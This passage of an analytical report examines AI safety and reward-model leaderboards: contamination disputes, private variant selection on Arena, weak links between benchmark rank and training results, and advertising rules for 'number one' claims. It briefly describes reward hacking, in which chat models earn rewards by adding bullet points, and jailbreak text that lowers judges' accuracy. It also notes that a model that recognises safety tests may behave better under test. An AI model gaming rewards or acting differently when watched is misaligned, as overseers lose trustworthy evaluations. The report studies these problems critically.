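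Wang is also a competitor, as first author of the paper behind Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a reward model that Skywork's new models had just beaten. One of Wang's supporting arguments is that Skywork's Llama model beat its Qwen3 model by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench after training on exactly the same data. Wang mistakenly took those gaps from the 40M model, which had extra training data. With the ordinary Llama model, they are 10.2 and 6.6.

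The ordinary Llama version, which leads Ai2's RewardBench 2 table, had the smallest drop of the five. The 40M version scored higher, but its failure in Wang's results is a good reason not to count it as the leader in a history of first places without further checks. Neither finding applies directly to RewardBench 2, which came out only a month before Skywork's models. Wang treats it as an exception because the contents of the other tests had mostly been public since 2024.

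### Skywork's later evidence

The Skywork team doesn't seem to have replied to Wang directly. A later version of the paper by Liu and colleagues doesn't mention the test, but it addresses two of Wang's complaints, about contamination and the lack of evidence that the reward models are useful for training.

To remove contamination, the team used Lambert's program to delete any training example that shared 13 consecutive words with a test prompt. It then searched both prompts and replies for shared runs as short as five words, used a language model to separate real copies from stock phrases, and found no further contamination. This check is more thorough than Lambert's, but the team ran it on its own data. Word matching also can't detect paraphrased test questions, as Wang had warned.

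To show that the reward models were useful, the team used them to train two small chat models, which it then tested on four sets of open-ended requests. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 when trained with the ordinary 2025 reward model and 34.4 when trained with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model from 2024. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 52.3 and 49.0. On the team's own unpublished data, the 2025 reward model agreed with human judgments 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

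These results support the ordinary model, but the team didn't report either experiment for the 40M version, which Wang had faulted. The four sets of requests also measure general quality, not safety. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, claims strong performance in such downstream uses as well as on the seven tests.

### Choosing the best of several hidden variants

A developer can also gain rank without contaminated data, by testing several variants in private and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). From about 5,800 votes collected between January and March 2025, the researchers traced ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was preparing to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's vision ranking. The researchers found no private variants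 from academic laboratories.

The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that one developer tested 27 variants before publishing a single model, which entered the ranking in second place. Meta's ranked model was different from the one the public could download. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customised to appeal to voters.

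Picking the best of several scores raises the expected result even when the variants are identical. Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of one model, each with a true rating of 1,200 and a standard error of 10 points. The scores will vary by chance, and the highest will be about two standard errors above the average, so the developer can expect to publish a rating of about 1,220.

| Identical copies tested | Expected gain, in standard errors | Expected gain if the error is 10 points |
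|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10, the measured ratings will have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points, and the highest-rated of 27 variants will score about 36 points above average. On average, 25 of those points reflect a better variant. The other 11 are luck and would disappear if new voters rated the same variant.

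Singh and colleagues tested both situations on the live site. Two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them, though that 17-point gap is well within the margin of error. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 31 points, so it is probably real.

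This kind of selection may also speed up turnover. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT replaced it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini retook first place a day later. Singh and colleagues argue that a developer is unlikely to finish two leading models within a week unless it is testing several variants in parallel. The dates fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a developer could have held back a finished model until a rival took the lead.

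Private testing also supplies data to train on. Cohere, where many of the researchers worked, raised its share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by increasing its private variants from one to three. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show what human voters would prefer. The experiment does show that training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's score on a related test.

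### What Arena disputed and what it changed

The size of the benefit from private testing is disputed. The main text of Singh and colleagues' paper puts it at about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that these figures depend almost entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It also argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that only the part of the gain that comes from luck is a bias. Arena reported that in its own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

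Arena's estimate looks reasonable for that many votes. A gain of 11 points from 50 identical copies implies a standard error of about five points, close to what Arena's recent margins of error suggest. But the current policy allows a score to settle after as few as 1,000 votes, when the error would be about 70% larger. The best of 27 identical variants would then gain roughly 17 to 21 points from luck, enough to have lifted the third model past the first in the late 2026 ranking described earlier. New votes gradually remove this advantage, so it mainly affects new leaders.

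Whether the practice was secret is partly a matter of wording. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, published rules for testing unreleased models in March of that year, and LMArena said any developer could use them. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to say explicitly in future that developers could test several variants, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* later did so. Small laboratories may well have been unaware of the option before then.

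Singh and colleagues also had a stake, since they began the study after submitting Cohere's models and noticing that voters saw them less often than rivals' models. This is a reason to check their interpretation, but in its reply Arena didn't dispute the count of 27 variants.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought Arena's first response missed the point. Arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. But developers can still pick the variant that scored best, because they see the private scores before deciding what to release. Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores.

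Arena has since tightened several rules. In 2025 it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, applies a "preliminary" label to any model first tested anonymously, however many variants the developer tested. But it no longer specifies how many votes are needed to remove the label, only that there must be "enough".

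The April 2026 policy also addresses the problem with Meta's entry. If the public can so far use a model only on Arena, a developer that wants a score for it at launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. A sentence in the April policy also allowed developers to choose their model's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but Arena's current policy omits it. System prompts could greatly affect the results of a safety test, since a developer could use them to tell a model to be unusually cautious.

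The rules still don't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tests or the scores of those it abandons. Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every score and a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena's only limit is its own capacity. Pre-release testing is common enough to matter. LMArena reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

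### Rehearsing on a public test

The questions and answers in a test like RewardBench are public, so a developer can score a hundred versions of a model on its own computers without the organiser's permission. It can then release the best one without anyone else knowing how many it tried.

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a reward model and picks the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score. The standard error of a score near 76 is about 1.1 points, but the versions share much of that error because they answer the same items and have similar strengths. If the correlation between their scores is 0.8, picking the best still adds about 0.8 points on average. That is more than Gemini 2.5 Flash's half-point lead over QRM-Gemma in Ai2's first results for the test.

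New votes gradually correct a lucky score on Arena, but on a fixed test only new questions can show how much of a score was luck.

Developers can avoid the problem by using separate data to choose between versions. During the first stage of their data collection, Liu and colleagues picked the best version of their reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs that their own annotators had checked. They also tracked its average score on six public tests to see which changes helped. This is normal practice, but it lets a public test influence development even when no test item enters the training data.

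### Private testing on safety rankings

No comparable count of hidden variants seems to exist for a safety ranking. The Arena study shows what developers did when they had the chance and first place was valuable, but not that they do the same for CASI or the AI Safety Index.

Private testing of variants is also harder to defend for safety rankings than for preference rankings. The Decoder reports that Arena's team defended the practice as good if it helps developers suit millions of people's preferences, which is a fair defence for a ranking that measures preferences. On a jailbreak test, however, a variant may score well because it blocks the particular attacks in the test. A developer that selects this variant gets a better score without necessarily getting a model that resists other attacks.

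Arena's Alignment Index, which ranks agents by their failures, should be harder to prepare for because it uses real sessions instead of a fixed set of questions. A developer could still try to tailor an agent to the judge. In an update of 17 November, reproduced in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena began using language models from several laboratories as judges and counting a failure only when most of them agreed. A developer can no longer do well just by tailoring an agent to one judge. The rankings stayed broadly the same after the change.

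But private testing may still affect the index. Arena's current policy covers agent sessions as well as votes between two answers, and Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models. A developer could use this data to see which variant deletes the fewest files without permission. Users benefit if the developer then fixes the underlying fault, but if it only picks the variant with the fewest recorded failures, some of the improvement may be luck.

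F5 Labs' monthly prompts give CASI some protection, since developers can't train on prompts that don't exist yet. Developers can still train on the methods, and F5 Labs suspected in 2025 that they were. A different weakness of the AI Safety Index is that some of its evidence comes from companies' own survey answers.

### Open or closed test sets

Wang proposed keeping some test data private, as the company Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboards, so that developers can't train on the questions or pick the model version that happens to suit them. Wang also argued that fully open tests put honest developers at a disadvantage, because publishing training data lets others check it for contamination, and developers who publish only the finished model are much less likely to be caught.

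The argument against secret tests is that outsiders found both problems described above using public data. Lambert could find the overlap because RewardBench's prompts and Skywork's training pairs were both available. Wang could remove the formatting instruction because JudgeBench was public, and could rerun the models because Skywork had released them. On a closed test, only the organisers could have made either check. Only they could find wrong labels, too, and a commercial organiser might not want to announce them.

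Test prompts are also hard to keep secret when the model is closed, because the organisers have to send each one to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models to Arena can collect all the prompts those models receive, while others may request only 20% of the data involving theirs. A private safety test has the same weakness unless the developer agrees not to keep the prompts. With an open-weight model, the organisers can run the whole test on their own machines.

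New questions offer some of the benefits of secret ones. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from new prompts and then published it, which lets others check the test but also lets later developers prepare for it. The results for models released before June 2025 are therefore the least likely to reflect such preparation.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) proposes choosing the test items only after the models have entered. The method starts with a large pool of unlabelled prompts and picks the prompts and replies on which two reward models disagree most. A trusted judge then decides which model is right, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the results into a ranking. A developer can't easily prepare for items that depend on its rivals' mistakes, and the organisers need to label only a few cases. But these are the most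 contentious cases, where the judge is also most likely to be wrong.

The most useful arrangement for safety rankings is probably a test with a public half and a hidden half drawn from the same source. Researchers could inspect the public half for errors, and organisers could compare each model's two scores. If a model scores much higher on the public half, the cause is probably contamination or selection. RewardBench 2's 450 safety prompts would be just enough for a rough check. For a model scoring about 90%, chance would not normally produce a gap of more than 5.5 points between two halves of 225 prompts. The check would detect a problem as large as the one Wang reported, but not the small advantage from picking the best of ten versions.

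## What first place predicts outside the test

A developer who switches to a new top-ranked reward model usually wants to train a better language model, not get a higher score on RewardBench. The direct way to check is to train the same language model with each reward model and compare the results, but this takes a lot of computing. Each training run took Malik and colleagues two days on 16 graphics processors, whereas testing an average 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes. The quick test is a good substitute only if higher-scoring reward models also produce better language models.

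### Higher scores, worse chat models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (September 2024), Frick, Li and colleagues ran a resource-intensive test on nine popular, high-scoring reward models. Three of them (ArmoRM, Nemotron-4-340B and Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model) had led the first RewardBench or would soon lead it.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored and ranked the replies to each prompt. The researchers paired its top reply, as the preferred one, with a rejected reply drawn at random from the ranking. They then used direct preference optimization to train nine copies of Llama on these pairs, so the copies differed only in which reward model had ranked their training data. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena under code names, along with three unaltered Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

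The RewardBench scores below come from Skywork's 2024 report and from Ghazaryan and Dönmez, who between them cover seven of the nine reward models.

| Reward model used in training | RewardBench score | Arena rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | – | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | – | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.7 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 1189 |
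| None (Llama 3.1 8B as released) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.6 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 1172 |

Frick and colleagues found that among these top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. For the seven models with scores in the table, the correlation is about −0.85, although with so few models the true value could be from about −0.3 to nearly −1. Nemotron and Skywork's 27B model both ranked above ArmoRM on RewardBench, but the chat models trained with them ended up 16 or 17 points below ArmoRM's and no better than the untrained Llama. That gap is larger than its margin of error of about 12 points, but it is small in practice, since voters would prefer the ArmoRM-trained model about 52% of the time.

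Frick also helped develop the Athene models, which did best. Frick's involvement is unlikely to explain the result, because the votes were blind and adjusting them for writing style left the same four reward models at the top. A bigger limitation is that the study used only one base model and one training method. The researchers also filtered out unsafe prompts, so the votes measure which models people liked, not which were safer.

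The same paper introduced a rival test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, whose scores correlated at 0.77 with the Arena ratings. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers compared many measures on the same nine models. They also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories tended to predict the outcome better than its average did. Their explanation is that a language model can exploit any weak area in the reward model during training. If so, a developer should look at a reward model's weakest categories before its overall rank.

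### Choosing answers and training models

A simpler use of reward models is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers to a request and the reward model picks the one to show the user. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small chat model. The questions came from seven tests of maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and general chat. The reward models' average results on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

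That is strong evidence that the overall score is useful for choosing answers. But none of the seven tests measures safety, so the result doesn't show that a high score in RewardBench 2's safety section leads to safer answers.

The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their own reward models to train the same Tulu chat model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Before this training, the chat model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

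| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu and deliberately made bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

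The three reward models with the highest scores were the best at choosing answers but among the worst for training. Training with the top scorer, at 72.9, raised the chat model's average by only 0.4 points, while training with a reward model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Among the nine in the first row, a higher score made no clear difference to the result, and the best result came from a reward model that scored 55.6.

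Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to two mismatches. The reward model may come from a different line of models than the chat model it trains, or it may have learned from different kinds of prompts. The first mismatch mattered even between Tulu and Llama Instruct, which are both built on the same Llama base model. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of the top-ranked reward model to their own model, instead of using the top-ranked model itself. The first RewardBench and two other tests had the same problem.

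None of the public leaders was among the 17. Skywork's own experiments, described earlier, suggest that its 2025 leader trains better chat models than its 2024 one. But the 2025 reward model is built on Llama and the 2024 one on Gemma, so when the chat model was also a Llama, part of the gain may come from using the same model family.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two judges with almost the same score can also have opposite effects on models trained with them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two generative judges on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, where RRM-32B scored 88.5 and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9. They then used each judge to train the same small chat model, Qwen3-8B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the chat model's performance on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

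Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' written explanations. They had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, check whether each explanation matched the real reason one reply was better. A judge might correctly pick a sympathetic reply over a cold one but cite the reply's bullet points as the reason. A chat model trained by such a judge can earn rewards by adding bullet points. RRM-32B gave faulty explanations for 36.7% of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

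This explanation is plausible, but it may also have helped that Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the chat model. Neither cause would show up in accuracy scores.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points to a more general problem with accuracy, which counts every wrong ranking equally even though some errors do no harm in training and a few even help. For example, if a reward model misjudges replies that the chat model almost never writes, the mistake will rarely affect training. Measures that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test built around individual users' preferences, also reports a closer link to training results than other tests have. Creators of new tests often report this, so the finding would be more convincing from a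 team that had not built one of the tests.

### What rank misses about social bias

Ghazaryan and Dönmez checked whether better-ranked reward models are also fairer. They turned existing datasets on safety, morals, ethics and stereotypes into preference pairs and ran 27 models on them. They studied five in detail, including the former leaders ArmoRM and INF-ORM.

Across the 24 models with published scores on the first RewardBench, rank was a good guide to some kinds of judgment. It correlated with accuracy on ethics (0.78), on moral norms (0.76) and on choosing safe replies over unsafe ones (0.67). But those models' scores ranged widely, from 47.8 to 95.0. Among the nine that scored above 83, the correlation with safety accuracy was only about 0.28, too low to distinguish from zero with so few models. INF-ORM had the highest RewardBench score but chose the safe reply in 88.3% of pairs, while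 the lower-ranked Skywork 8B did so in 92.2%.

To test for stereotyping, the researchers gave each reward model a sentence about a person and two possible continuations, one that fit a stereotype and one that went against it. Higher-ranked models were more likely to favour the continuation that went against the stereotype for race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, which was not statistically significant. INF-ORM scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 63% of the gender pairs and ArmoRM in 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer who switched from one leader to the other would have gained little on gender stereotyping.

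Even the race and religion results may have little to do with rank. They disappeared when the researchers compared models within the same family, so the choice of base model seems to matter more.

An overall bias score can hide differences between gender and racial bias. Skywork's 8B model favoured stereotypes in about half of all pairs, which looks neutral, but it did so in 64% of the gender pairs and 43% of the race pairs.

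The researchers didn't train chat models with these reward models, so they couldn't measure how much of the bias would reach users. Some results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On one set of moral judgments, INF-ORM was right in 39.4% of pairs when the prompt asked whether an action was acceptable, and in 99.6% when it asked for a description of an acceptable action.

### Small changes in wording

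*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this sensitivity on RewardBench. The team altered the benchmark's items in 28 ways that should not affect which reply is better, then retested ten highly ranked models from December 2024. The table shows accuracy before and after five of the changes for three Skywork models. The first two are retrained reward models and the third is a generative judge.

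| Change to the items | Skywork 27B | Skywork 8B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 83% to 68% | 91% to 75% | 92% to 82% |
| Typing errors | 83% to 66% | 91% to 87% | 92% to 90% |
| Swapped answer formats in maths | 91% to 71% | 95% to 73% | 97% to 83% |
| Misleading comments in code | 80% to 39% | 93% to 22% | 99% to 42% |
| Jailbreak text around unsafe requests | 93% to 86% | 91% to 95% | 92% to 98% |

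Formatting explains the maths result. In RewardBench's maths items, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading, so a reward model can do well by scoring boxes highly without checking the maths. This differs from contamination because the model can learn to prefer boxes without having seen any test items.

The order of the models changed too. Of the seven conventional reward models, the most accurate on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. On unsafe requests, Skywork's 27B model fell from first to sixth when Wu and colleagues added the jailbreak text in the table, while QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from last to first. The effect also varied between jailbreaks. One jailbreak barely affected Skywork's 8B model but cut the accuracy of Meta's Self-taught Evaluator from 91% to 8%.

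Wu and colleagues may have run Skywork's 27B model in a way that lowered its accuracy. It got only 79% of the original items right in their study, although its published RewardBench score is 94.3. The two studies average the items differently, but that can't explain such a large gap. The other two models in the table don't have this problem, and they also lost accuracy after the first four changes.

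Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrased replies similar scores. It did worse than a standard version on all four main sections of the original RewardBench, so it would have ranked lower. But when the researchers used both models to choose among 64 answers or to select training data, a language model judge preferred the robust version's results in up to 59% of comparisons. Safety was an exception, because the robust version lost less accuracy on the altered items but was still slightly less accurate on them than the standard one.

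### From chat-model rankings to real use

For chat models, the equivalent check would compare a model's safety rank at release with later incidents, attacks by outside testers or its behaviour with ordinary users. Agreement between safety tests is weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 led both CASI and the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index in late 2025, but that doesn't show companies using it had fewer incidents.

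Serious failures are rare, so comparing models' failure rates directly would take a lot of data. Suppose one model causes harm in one conversation out of 100,000 and another in two. Researchers would need about 1.2 million conversations with each model before the expected difference reached two standard errors. Developers may have that much data, but outsiders seldom do. The comparison would also have to allow for different users and for any filters that companies add. Models lead CASI for about 11 weeks on average, so a leader could lose first place before anyone had collected enough data.

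Arena's Alignment Index comes closer to this kind of evidence because it counts failures in real sessions. Its results also suggest that a model can behave well in ordinary work and still be easy to jailbreak. Grok 4.7 was among the highest-scoring models on the index, while Grok 4.5 had been the easiest to jailbreak of the four models FAR.AI tested in July. These are different versions, though, so xAI may have improved its model in between.

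A model that can recognise a safety test may behave better during the test than it does with users, in which case its rank would overstate how safe it is.

### Real progress or movement within the test

The early reward models offer the strongest case for treating fast turnover as progress. Scores on the newer questions of RewardBench 2 also rose sharply from Starling to ArmoRM to Skywork's 2024 model. Given the 0.87 correlation, a developer who used each new leader to choose between answers would probably have got better answers each time.

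First place is a weaker guide to how useful a reward model is for training. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of a higher score levelled off once a well-matched reward model reached about 50. Starling scored below that level and ArmoRM well above it, so that change of leader could have mattered. Later changes would have made little difference by this measure, and in Frick and colleagues' study, replacing ArmoRM with Skywork's model made the chat model slightly worse. A new leader could therefore be better than the previous one for one use and worse for another.

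Malik and colleagues suggest that other developers may have tuned their reward models to the first RewardBench. Scores on the old and new tests had a correlation of 0.97 among the 17 reward models that the researchers trained and used for PPO, but the correlation was weaker among other developers' models.

CASI scores give some support to both views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about five points between February and October 2025 as the attacks changed. By October, Sonnet 4 scored three points higher, so the newer model resisted the newer attacks better. But Haiku 4.5 also lost points when the prompts became harder in June 2026, so some of its earlier resistance had been specific to the attacks in the old test.

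## How labs, reviewers and regulators should cite a safety ranking

A first-place ranking supports a claim about one test on one day, so a company that uses it to call its product "the safest model" is claiming much more than it can show. A narrower claim gives the rank or score with the date, the test version and the exact model version. Readers can check that claim, and it stays true after another model takes the lead.

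### What a dated claim contains

A full dated claim has eight parts. Each helps prevent a mistake that someone has made, or could easily make, with the rankings in earlier sections. The right-hand column shows the eight parts for Claude Fable 5, which led CASI in August 2026.

| Part | What can go wrong without it | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | *AdaJudge* described a model that led in 2024 as the leader in 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
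| Test version | Readers compare scores from different tests | CASI, August 2026 edition |
| Model version and settings | Readers credit one setting's score to another | Revised version of July 2026; effort setting not published |
| Score and its error | A lucky score looks exact | 98.01; error not published, but roughly 0.14 or more |
| Gap to the next entry | A near tie looks like a clear win | 0.39 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 |
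| Who ran the test | A developer's own figure looks independent | F5 Labs |
| Known contamination | A model gets credit for questions it saw in training | None known |
| Archived copy | The organisers change the table and nobody can check the claim | A saved copy of the table, with the date of saving |

The test version matters even for figures that seem to describe only the model. In F5 Labs' archive, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability figure fell from 84.5% in April 2025 to 44.44% in May because the organisers switched to a different set of seven capability tests, not because the model got worse. In their April notes, the organisers ask readers to record the version number whenever they cite a figure. This is good advice, but few people seem to follow it.

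Settings can matter as much. In October 2025 xAI's Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh on CASI with reasoning on, scoring 80.69, and eleventh with it off, scoring 70.65. Model names need the same care, because tables can mislabel models and organisers can rename rows. The April 2025 table lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B twice, with scores of 71.46 and 52.91. The second row is actually DeepSeek-R1, a different model, which had scored 52.91 the month before. In July 2026 Arena changed "Kimi K3" to "Kimi K3 (Max)" on its agent leaderboard to show the effort level, so anyone who had cited the old name without saving a copy would have pointed readers to a row that no longer existed.

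Suppose a company that resells Claude Fable 5 had advertised it in August 2026 as "the safest model". A dated version would read:

> On 6 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the August edition of CASI, F5 Labs' test of resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injections. It scored 98.01 out of 100, 0.39 points more than Claude Sonnet 5. A gap that small could be due to chance.

The settings, the estimate of error, the contamination check and the link to the saved table can go in a note underneath. If there is only room for a few words, "first on CASI in August 2026, in a near tie" is far better than "the safest model". The note should list any details the organisers haven't published, because readers may otherwise assume they don't matter. A developer should also add how many versions it tested before choosing the one it entered, since usually nobody else knows.

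### A leaderboard that supplies most of the parts

Organisers can make dated claims much easier to write. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), from the team behind Google's phone software, covers coding rather than safety, but it keeps old tables by date and lists the test version, effort setting and agent program used to run each model. It also shows a range beside every score.

In the table for 11 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first, passing 40.0% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranks second with 37.3%. Sonnet's range is 24 to 56%, which overlaps with the ranges of ten of the other 16 models. The archive gives results for each of the 30 tasks, so outsiders can make the more precise paired comparison that CASI's tables don't allow.

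Each model attempted each task five times. Sonnet did better than Opus on six tasks, Opus did better on another six, and they tied on 18. Overall, Sonnet passed four more of its 150 attempts than Opus did, a lead of 2.7 percentage points. The standard error of that lead, calculated from the differences on each task, is about six points, more than twice the lead itself. Without one task, on which Sonnet passed four attempts and Opus none, the two models tie at 56 passes each.

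A claim should also name the measure. The organisers count passes and also record how close each attempt came to a full solution. In the archive, Sonnet ranks first on passes but ninth on closeness, where Opus ranks first, so either model could accurately be called "first on the Android benchmark".

### When a claim should expire

A claim about a ranking stays true after the table changes if it is in the past tense and gives the table's date. "Fable 5 is first" was false by late November, when F5 Labs had Claude Sonnet 5 at the top, but "Fable 5 ranked first in the CASI table of 6 August 2026" will always be true.

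A company that says its model "ranks first" has to keep checking that it still does. If the median reign is seven weeks and the rate of turnover is constant, a new leader has about a 91% chance of still being first after one week and about a 74% chance after three. On CASI, if a company had skipped one update, its claim would have been false about 41% of the time.

I would not choose one fixed period for every leaderboard.

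A company should stop saying in the present tense that its model ranks first as soon as another entry passes it, the organisers publish a new edition, or the company changes or withdraws the version the organisers tested. If the leaderboard updates daily, the company should also drop the claim when nobody has checked it for a week or two.

Papers and printed brochures should state a ranking in the past tense, because nobody can correct them later and a new leader has only about an 8% chance of still being first after 26 weeks. For a frozen leaderboard, the accurate wording is that a model was first when the organisers stopped taking entries.

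### UK rules on "number one" claims

In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints under a code from the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP). The code also covers companies' claims on their own websites. CAP's *Types of claims no 1*, which is guidance and doesn't bind the ASA, says people usually take a bare "number 1" to mean best-selling. A developer that advertised "the UK's number one AI model" might need sales figures, rather than a safety score, to support the claim.

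Naming the ranking changes how readers understand a claim. The ASA accepted, for example, that people would read "number one heating company on Trustpilot" as a statement about ratings on that review site. The advertiser must hold the evidence before the advertisement appears, and must either give readers enough information to check the comparison or tell them where to find it.

A ranking claim that gives a date and a named source can still mislead if it leaves out the filters used. In 2025 the broadband company Community Fibre called itself the "#1 rated internet provider on Trustpilot", and one of its pages gave the date 3 June 2025. The ASA found that the company came top only after someone sorted the list by number of reviews and filtered it by city and star rating. The filters cut about 400 companies to 20. Community Fibre had a rating of 4.6, while the top company in the unfiltered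 category had 4.9. An AI developer would be doing the same if it claimed first place after filtering out closed or larger models without mentioning the filter.

The ASA's *Vodafone Ltd* ruling went against a claim that named the tester and the year, "nPerf. 2019". The result came from 35,664 tests by people who chose to download an app, and a third of the tests were in London. The ASA wasn't satisfied that the tests represented mobile users across the country. It also objected that readers couldn't find out how the tester had weighted speed, streaming and other measures in the final score. Safety rankings that average several domains could have the same problem if the organisers don't publish the weights.

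A citation should also name the part of the ranking that supports the claim. CAP describes a 2023 case in which the ASA found advertisements by the phone company EE misleading. EE had good evidence that it was "No 1 for 5G", but the advertisements referred to a whole report when the evidence came from one set of data within it. Likewise, if a reward model leads only the safety section of RewardBench 2, the citation should name that section.

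Readers may also need free access to the results. RPC's *P&G* (2020), a law firm's account of another ruling, describes an advertisement that called a dishwasher tablet the best on test. The consumer group Which? had given it the highest score, but only subscribers could see the results, so the ASA ruled that the public couldn't verify the claim. Readers can easily check a claim to first place on CASI against F5 Labs' public table, but they might not be able to easily check a claim that a model resists a particular kind of attack better than any rival, because those results are part of a commercial product.

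### How old the evidence can be

None of these UK sources sets a fixed time after which a "number one" claim expires. Mishcon de Reya's *The art of playing fair in comparative advertising* (2025) advises companies to have up-to-date evidence, and the rulings give some idea of how recent it needs to be.

In May 2015 Sky advertised the "fastest peak time speeds", citing a November 2014 report by the communications regulator, Ofcom. The ASA didn't object to the report's age, as it was the latest edition. But Sky also submitted an 18-month-old test of its wireless routers, and the ASA was concerned that newer models had since replaced some of them. By this reasoning, whether a new edition or new products have come out matters more than the number of months. CAP's *Types of claims best selling* gives a similar example. Ryanair could call itself "Europe's number one airline" because it had carried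 the most passengers over a reasonable period before the advertisements.

AI models and test editions change much faster than routers or airlines. A six-month-old CASI result would be several editions old, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the Sky ruling for a claim that old.

Sky lost the case on different grounds. Ofcom had measured fixed-line speeds, but the ASA thought that people would expect the same speeds over Wi-Fi, and that a footnote about fixed-line performance wasn't prominent enough to correct that impression. Calling a model "the safest", with a footnote about jailbreak tests, is open to the same objection. Readers could easily take the claim to cover bad medical advice or an agent that deletes files, neither of which CASI measures.

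### US rules

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the company needs at least the level of support it advertises. The policy has no special rule for first-place rankings or their dates. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and the cost of getting the evidence. The potential harm suggests a high standard for safety claims, because a buyer who trusts a false one may skip other precautions.

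The policy also covers claims that an advertisement implies. "Ranked first for safety" literally describes a position in a table, but a reasonable buyer may take it to mean that the product is safe, so a developer should be able to support that claim too. Later tests don't make up for a lack of evidence when the claim was made.

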